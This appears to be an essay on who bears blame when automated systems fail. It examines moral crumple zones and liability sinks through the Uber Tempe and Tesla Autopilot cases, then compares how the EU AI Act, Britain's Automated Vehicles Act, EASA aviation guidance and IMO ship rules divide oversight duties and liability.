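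The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where an operator with limited control takes too much of the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light wrongly suggested that a stuck valve had closed. A false valve indicator later misled all seven Halden crews who faced one, so operators who make this mistake are not necessarily careless.

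Tom Lawton, a hospital doctor, and colleagues introduced the term "liability sink" in 2024 for a similar problem in medicine. A doctor may be liable for a patient's injury after following an AI system's bad recommendation or wrongly ignoring a good one, while the system's developer might pay nothing.

Matthias writes about who deserves blame, while Lawton's group and Elish describe who receives it. Elish includes damage to an operator's reputation, while Lawton's group concentrates on legal liability, which a doctor can bear even if colleagues think the doctor acted reasonably. The two problems can occur together, because if nobody clearly deserves blame for a death, the person closest to the controls is easy to blame.

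### Knowledge and control at Tempe

The driver could have foreseen the harm and done something about it, so she largely met the usual conditions for blame. She knew that Uber banned phones, had trained for pedestrians who crossed outside crosswalks, and could have looked at the road. But she could not control how little protection remained if she looked away.

Uber also met the conditions. Matthias's argument depends on developers being unable to predict what a learning machine will do, and nobody could have predicted this exact sequence of classifications. But Uber's engineers had decided that the system would discard an object's past positions whenever its classification changed, and that it would hold back its braking in an emergency. The company knew that its cars would meet people crossing away from crosswalks, because it trained its drivers to watch for them. Its cars had driven this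 route about 50,000 times.

The Tempe collision is therefore a poor example of a responsibility gap, because several parties could have foreseen the danger and reduced it. It is a better example of a moral crumple zone, though not a perfect one, since the driver had real control for at least two seconds. It was fair to blame her, but unfair that she alone faced criminal punishment for a death that Uber's decisions had made much more likely.

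If the driver had left the phone at home but her attention had drifted for six seconds after 39 uneventful minutes, the car would have behaved in the same way, and Herzberg would probably still have died. The driver would deserve much less blame, but Uber's shortfalls would be just as serious, so an assessment of the company should not depend on how badly its driver behaved.

### Two objections

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that AI creates no responsibility gap. Responsibility takes several forms, so even where blame would be unfair, people can demand explanations, impose consequences and require changes. What happened after the Tempe collision partly supports Tigard. Uber brought back the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and created a safety department, even though no court had found against the company.

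But these other forms of responsibility work only if somebody can insist on them. The NTSB had the power to investigate Uber, and Arizona's governor suspended its tests. A smaller company, or one whose failure harmed people less visibly, might never have had to explain itself. Tigard may be right that somebody can always be asked for an answer, but a family that gets no explanation or compensation would reasonably feel that a gap remained.

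Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring argued in 2023 that responsibility gaps can be valuable. Being to blame for a serious harm is a heavy burden, and so is having to make the decision that leads to it. If a machine decides and nobody is to blame, people are spared both. For example, a doctor might be glad not to have to decide which of two patients gets the last bed.

Ryan and colleagues reject leaving gaps in responsibility. They want to clarify responsibility so that people do not face unfair blame and engineers can learn from failures. Their argument is convincing for cases like Tempe. Even if responsibility had been left unassigned on paper, the police, the press and the courts would still have looked for someone to blame, and there was video of the driver.

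A society that separated compensation from blame could keep some of the benefit that Munch and colleagues describe. Ryan and colleagues note that the law can make someone liable without fault. A company could pay for every injury its cars caused, even if no one had behaved badly. This would help the victim's family and give the company a reason to prevent collisions, although someone would still have to investigate what went wrong.

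### Just culture

A just culture protects staff who report problems, but organisations that adopt one usually treat reckless choices differently from honest errors. Most would consider it reckless to stream a television show while supervising an experimental car.

James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, suggested asking whether a similarly trained colleague might have done the same. Some of the Tempe driver's colleagues at Uber had. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company found 18 drivers who had broken its phone rule, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number was probably higher, because Uber checked recordings infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a problem. This shows that the company had a problem with the job as well as with one employee, though it does not excuse the Tempe driver.

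Uber encouraged drivers to report their own violations and those of their colleagues, but its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone at the wheel, so a driver who struggled to stay alert had good reason to say nothing. Uber later introduced a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when a driver looks away for several seconds. The company describes the camera as a coaching tool. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two, and let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. These changes should help drivers before a lapse causes an accident, provided they trust the company not to use the recordings mainly to punish them.

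### How people divide blame

Experiments give some support to Elish's worry. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had two drivers, either of which could be a person or a machine, and the second could override the first. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Both made mistakes in Tempe, where the system failed to brake and the driver failed to intervene.

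In another set of experiments, Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado (2021) found that participants blamed automated cars more than human drivers for mistakes. This is compatible with the earlier result, because no person shared control with the machine in these experiments. People may judge a machine harshly when it acts alone but shift the blame to a human who was supposed to be watching. If so, a company could reduce the blame for its machine's failures just by putting someone in the driver's seat.

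The participants read short descriptions and had nothing at stake, whereas jurors hear weeks of evidence about design and marketing and discuss it before deciding. The experiments also don't establish how much blame each party deserves, so a difference in the blame given to person and machine is not always a bias.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In a later case, a jury could divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. According to Insurance Journal (2026), McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The Tesla hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

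According to Expert Institute, McGee had also pressed the accelerator, which disabled the braking function of the car's cruise control. This was a strong point for Tesla, because he had overridden part of the automation as well as looking away. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car had led to the crash.

Tesla's own marketing made it harder to blame the driver alone. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video, later found to be staged, in which the company told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". That description closely fits a liability sink, although the video does not prove what McGee believed on the day of the crash.

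On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It was the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation, according to the law firm WSHB. The jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's family and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla had to pay 33 per cent of this:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) = $42.57 million

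The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter and were not reduced in line with Tesla's share of the fault. Tesla therefore owed $242.57 million, or about 74 per cent of the total award, although it bore a third of the responsibility. The jury put most of the blame on the driver but did not accept that the driver's fault cancelled out Tesla's. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) is therefore only partly right to suggest that the company's strategy of blaming the driver may no longer persuade juries.

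*Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* reports that McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled. Each percentage point of fault that the jury moved from McGee to Tesla was worth $1.29 million to the plaintiffs, so they had a strong reason to examine Tesla's conduct. The Tempe driver's prosecution gave nobody else a similar reason to examine Uber's. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber, and the family had settled its claim.

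Before the trial, Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and the company appealed. Business groups told the appeal court that the award could stifle the development of new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that such awards encourage safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

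By 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Tesla treats recklessness and a defect as alternatives, but at Tempe a distracted driver and a badly designed test both contributed to the same death.

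## How current rules divide duties between operators, developers and companies

After the deaths at Tempe and Key Largo, investigators and courts had to work out who was responsible. Newer rules assign duties before a system goes into use. The table compares four sets of rules at the start of December 2026, when most of the duties they impose did not yet apply. Laws often use "operator" to mean a company, so the first row shows who would do an operator's work.

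| | EU AI Act | UK Automated Vehicles Act | EU aviation proposals | International work on autonomous ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts as operator? | People whom the organisation using the system assigns to oversee it | A "user-in-charge" in the car, or the staff of a licensed company | Pilot, air traffic controller or other user | Master, on board or ashore, and remote operators |
| What is the task? | Monitor the system and overrule or stop it | Take control when the car demands it. The company responds to problems on journeys without a user-in-charge | Use the system's advice, or oversee its decisions | Command the ship and intervene when necessary |
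| What must the person have? | Information about limits, a way to override, training, authority and support | A demand they can perceive and enough time to respond | Workable alerts, explanations, training and override | The means to intervene |
| When does the duty pass on? | An organisation that substantially modifies the system takes on its developer's duties | When the user takes control or the time allowed runs out | Unsettled for the most advanced systems | When another master takes over |
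| Who answers for harm? | Companies face fines. Other laws govern compensation | Insurer pays first. The company behind the car faces sanctions | Pilot in command and airline, under existing law | Mainly the shipowner, under existing law |
| Which method would show compliance? | Task analysis, then simulator trials that include wrong answers | Takeover trials, and staffing calculations for the licensed company | Function allocation, then error analysis of the person and machine together | Responsibility model that covers handovers and lost connections |

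### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider of an AI system is the party that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the party that uses it professionally. For the diagnostic aid, the provider would be the software supplier and the deployer would be the company that runs the plant.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider of a high-risk system must build in safeguards that let people oversee it effectively, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the current text, lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A plant could test whether the people overseeing the AI aid can do each of them.

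| Overseers must be able to | Evidence the plant could collect |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice faults | Separate error rates for ordinary and unusual accidents, and simulator sessions in which an instrument fails |
| Stay aware that they may rely on it too much | The share of deliberately wrong answers that crews accept |
| Interpret its output correctly | Whether crews know how often an answer with 95 per cent confidence is right |
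| Disregard or reverse its output | The time left to settle a disagreement and isolate the right generator |
| Intervene, or stop it safely | Whether crews can finish handling the accident with the aid switched off |

The fourth test could be the hardest to pass. By the earlier time estimate, any disagreement with the aid would probably take a slow crew past the 20-minute limit, so they would have too little time to overrule the aid even though they had the authority to. An inspector who checked only for an override button would miss this lack of time.

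According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight of the AI system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could be dangerous, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Someone on every shift would therefore need the authority to switch off the AI system, and the plant's responsibility model should name that person.

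Neither article sets a limit on workload. A company could assign oversight to an overloaded shift supervisor and argue that the supervisor is competent and trained. The best legal ground for objecting would be the word "support", with a workload assessment as evidence. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by a practitioner, lists documentation of human oversight among the common gaps.

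Article 14 requires a second human check only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately. For other systems, the company has to decide whether a second checker would help.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law. National Law Review puts critical infrastructure in the first group and medical devices in the second. For aircraft and cars, the requirements apply to manufacturers only through each sector's own law, and the 2026 amendment moved machinery to the same arrangement.

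A diagnostic aid at a nuclear plant could be in the first group, since the Act's list includes safety components used in supplying electricity. Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the amendment's preamble, systems meant solely for "user assistance" do not meet the first condition. A supplier might describe the aid that way, but if crews came to depend on it, its failure could still endanger people. The plant should therefore use its own task analysis, rather than the supplier's description, to decide how much depends on the aid.

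Systems on the market before the relevant date, and new units of the same model, are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore keep buying an exempt system for years, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also weakened a general duty to make staff literate in AI. Employers must now support staff in learning about AI but need not guarantee any particular level of literacy, although people who oversee high-risk systems will still need the competence that Article 26 requires.

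A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, usually whichever is higher. The fine does not compensate an injured person, who has to claim under other laws.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car passes the self-driving test only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needed constant watching, like Uber's at Tempe, would fail. A test driver watching such a car in Britain would not be a user-in-charge and would have no immunity under the Act.

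The user-in-charge is a person who is in the car and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is on. If the car needs this person to drive, it issues a "transition demand", which starts a period for taking over. The government must set requirements that secure five things, as far as is reasonably practicable:

- Anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities.
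- The period is long enough for the person to prepare and take control.
- The car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime.
- The car gives another signal when the period ends.
- The car deals safely with a person who has not taken over by then.

The Act does not set the length of the period. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping normally requires a car that gets no response to an ordinary demand to wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. In the earlier invented example of takeover times, one driver in 100 needed longer than that, so the fifth requirement matters as much as the second. A manufacturer could test the second by interrupting people absorbed in something else, and the fifth by having drivers do nothing.

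Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives. The protection can continue after a takeover. For example, if the car hands over control two seconds before a collision that it has already made unavoidable, the person commits no driving offence unless their own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

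The immunity normally ends with the transition period, but it continues if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the missed demand. In a criminal trial, the defendant must prove that they were the user-in-charge and, normally, that the transition period had not ended. To rely on the car's failure, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Much of this evidence will be in the car's data, so the defendant's protection will depend partly on whether the company records the demand accurately and shares the record.

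In other respects, the user-in-charge still counts as the driver. Addleshaw Goddard's *Why is the AV Act important?* gives the examples of paying tolls, making sure passengers wear seat belts and not using a phone. The phone rule makes it easier to respond to a demand, but it will be hard to enforce if people expect a self-driving car to free them from paying attention.

Every authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is generally responsible for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. This will usually be the manufacturer or developer, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation, and the Act also provides for fines and orders to put things right. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, and the offence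 is aggravated if someone dies or is seriously injured. Senior managers can be personally liable. These powers give investigators more ways to pursue a company than prosecutors used after Tempe.

Victims do not have to wait for that process. Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving cars* (2024) explains that, under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays civil claims first and then recovers the money from whoever is liable.

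The Act also limits marketing that could confuse people about what a car can do. A British company that released a staged video like Tesla's might have to answer for the video as well as for any crash.

A car may also travel without a user-in-charge if a licensed company oversees the journey. The company has general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them. Using a car with neither a driver nor this oversight can lead to two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone. The Act does not say how many cars one employee may supervise. A company applying for a licence could justify its chosen number with a fan-out calculation that allows for events affecting the whole fleet.

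Most of this still depends on regulations. Ministers cannot authorise any car under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025 the government said it would bring forward pilots of driverless passenger services to spring 2026 and put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. In December 2025 it asked for evidence on the detailed rules, including those for users-in-charge and licensed companies.

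### Levels of AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by its relationship with the person using it. EASA (2026) described four levels in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators:

- Level 0: the system collects and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or feeding into decisions.
- Level 1: it helps a person obtain information, analyse it or decide.
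- Level 2: it works with a person and makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically, under that person's oversight.
- Level 3: it acts with little or no human intervention at the time.

The diagnostic aid would be at Level 1. Level 2 covers much of the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, so a safety case would still have to state whether the machine acts only after someone approves or acts unless someone stops it.

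In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. They cover Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation, but its September 2026 list of recent work did not include it. In June 2026, EASA also released draft guidance on Level 3, where the user may be elsewhere or absent altogether, and took comments until 12 August.

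The AI Act applies to aviation only in part. When the EU writes new aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's design requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. This obligation does not cover the deployer's duties in Article 26, so an airline's duty to train and support its pilots will still come from aviation law.

EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". Boeing would have struggled to defend its untested assumptions about how 737 MAX pilots would respond if asked that question. To answer it, a manufacturer would need to do a task analysis of the abnormal case and run a simulator trial based on that analysis.

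EASA also suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This could give companies a financial incentive to claim that an employee checks everything. If the employee sees the tool's answer first, the check may be far from independent. Before accepting such a claim, regulators should ask for measurements of how many wrong outputs the checkers catch.

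Existing European rules make the pilot in command responsible for the operation of the aircraft, whether or not that pilot is at the controls. At Level 2, this would leave the pilot responsible for some decisions the machine makes. Engineers could use the Georgia Tech audit of authority and responsibility to identify those decisions. EASA asks who remains responsible under advanced automation but does not answer the question.

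### Masters and remote operators at sea

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been developing a code for autonomous ships. Its safety committee's road map, revised in June 2025, scheduled a voluntary version for adoption in May 2026 and a mandatory one to take effect on 1 January 2032. Between those dates, the committee planned to collect experience from ships using the voluntary code.

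An IMO working group agreed in 2023 that every autonomous ship should have a human master, regardless of how much it can do by itself. The master may be ashore, depending on the technology and on whether anyone is aboard, but should have the means to intervene when necessary. Several masters may serve during one voyage, but only one at a time. Remote operators are qualified people who run some or all of the ship's functions from a centre on land.

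A master ashore depends on a data link to control the ship. If the link fails, as in the York group's invented collision, the master is still in command but cannot steer. The shipowner therefore needs to show what the ship will do then and who will warn nearby vessels. If analysts apply the guideword "missing" to the link in a responsibility model, they should identify both questions before the ship sails.

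Handovers between masters need the same attention. Two control centres could each believe the other is in charge, or the new master could accept command before understanding the traffic around the ship. A task table for the handover should include a cue, the information the new master needs, and a confirmation that both centres can see. The shipowner should also measure how long a new master needs to understand the situation.

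Older maritime law does not fit remote work well. The international convention on seafarers' training covers people serving on board, so it does not by itself set qualifications for operators ashore. A 1910 convention on collisions bases liability on fault, so each party bears its own losses if a collision is accidental or its cause remains in doubt. An unexplained error by a navigation system could therefore create a responsibility gap, in which the owner of a ship that was not at fault has to pay for its losses.

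### Claims against the manufacturer

None of these rules fully settles who compensates an injured person. A new EU product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by an update, a missing safety update, or what the product learned after sale, if these were within the manufacturer's control.

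Claimants still have to prove a defect, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, though the manufacturer can try to disprove it. One wrong answer may not be enough to prove a defect, because software that occasionally misses a growth during a colonoscopy may still be as safe as people are entitled to expect.

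The delay to the AI Act weakens the presumption based on safety rules. A patient injured in 2027 by a newly marketed device could not rely on a breach of Article 14, because the article will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. The patient could still argue that poor provision for oversight made the device defective, but would have to prove the defect or find another ground for presuming it.

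The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can blame the operator. If a defect and somebody else's mistake both cause an injury, the mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. In the Florida case, Tesla owed only 33 per cent of the $129 million in compensation. Under the directive, a manufacturer found liable on the same facts would owe the victims the full $129 million and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, which made up most of what Tesla owed.

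This reduces the risk of an operator becoming a liability sink but does not remove it, because a patient can still sue a doctor or hospital for negligence under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a deployer's failure to follow the instructions for a high-risk system led to the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against deployers therefore still depend on 27 sets of national rules, and a patient may find it easier to sue the developer than the hospital that gave a doctor too little time to check the software.

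The product liability directive does not apply to nuclear accidents where international nuclear conventions already cover the damage. These conventions generally make the company that runs the plant solely liable to the public, even if a supplier's software contributed to the accident. The company can usually recover money from the supplier only if their contract allows it or the supplier intended the harm. A plant that buys a diagnostic aid should therefore write the developer's duties into the contract, including testing the aid with failed instruments and giving notice of every update.

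### Can people carry out these duties?

In 2022, Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make flawed algorithms look acceptable while shifting blame to front-line staff. He proposed that before a public body starts using an algorithm, it should have to justify that use and produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

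Green's survey covered public bodies, whose staff may have less training and practice than a nuclear crew. But his argument fits the evidence that people monitor machines poorly and can make good answers worse, which a law cannot change by requiring overseers to be competent.

Regulators have accepted part of the criticism. EASA acknowledges in its conference paper that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and treats oversight as one safeguard among several. Its preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, adds that some systems should have built-in limits that the systems themselves cannot override. These replies are sensible, but being aware of a bias does not prevent it. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but it does not set a minimum share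 of wrong answers that overseers must catch.

In Britain, the dispute was about whether drivers could take over in time. Thatcham Research, the insurance industry's vehicle safety centre, objected in 2020 that automated lane-keeping systems were not truly automated because they relied on the driver to take back control. The Act addresses much of this objection by removing the driver's duty to monitor and requiring the car to cope if the driver doesn't respond. Safety then depends on the car's fallback, and stopping in a live motorway lane can also be dangerous.

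The British approach is the most convincing of the four because it does not depend on every person responding. It is harder to copy where a machine cannot safely stop, such as an aircraft in flight or a reactor's cooling system after a trip. In those cases, somebody has to show that the operator can do the job.

A regulator could ask for that evidence directly. Suppose 14 crews each receive one wrong answer from the diagnostic aid, and 12 correct it before the time limit. The true success rate could be from about 57 to 98 per cent. The plant could reasonably claim that crews correct more than half of such errors in time, but it would need many more trials to claim 90 per cent.
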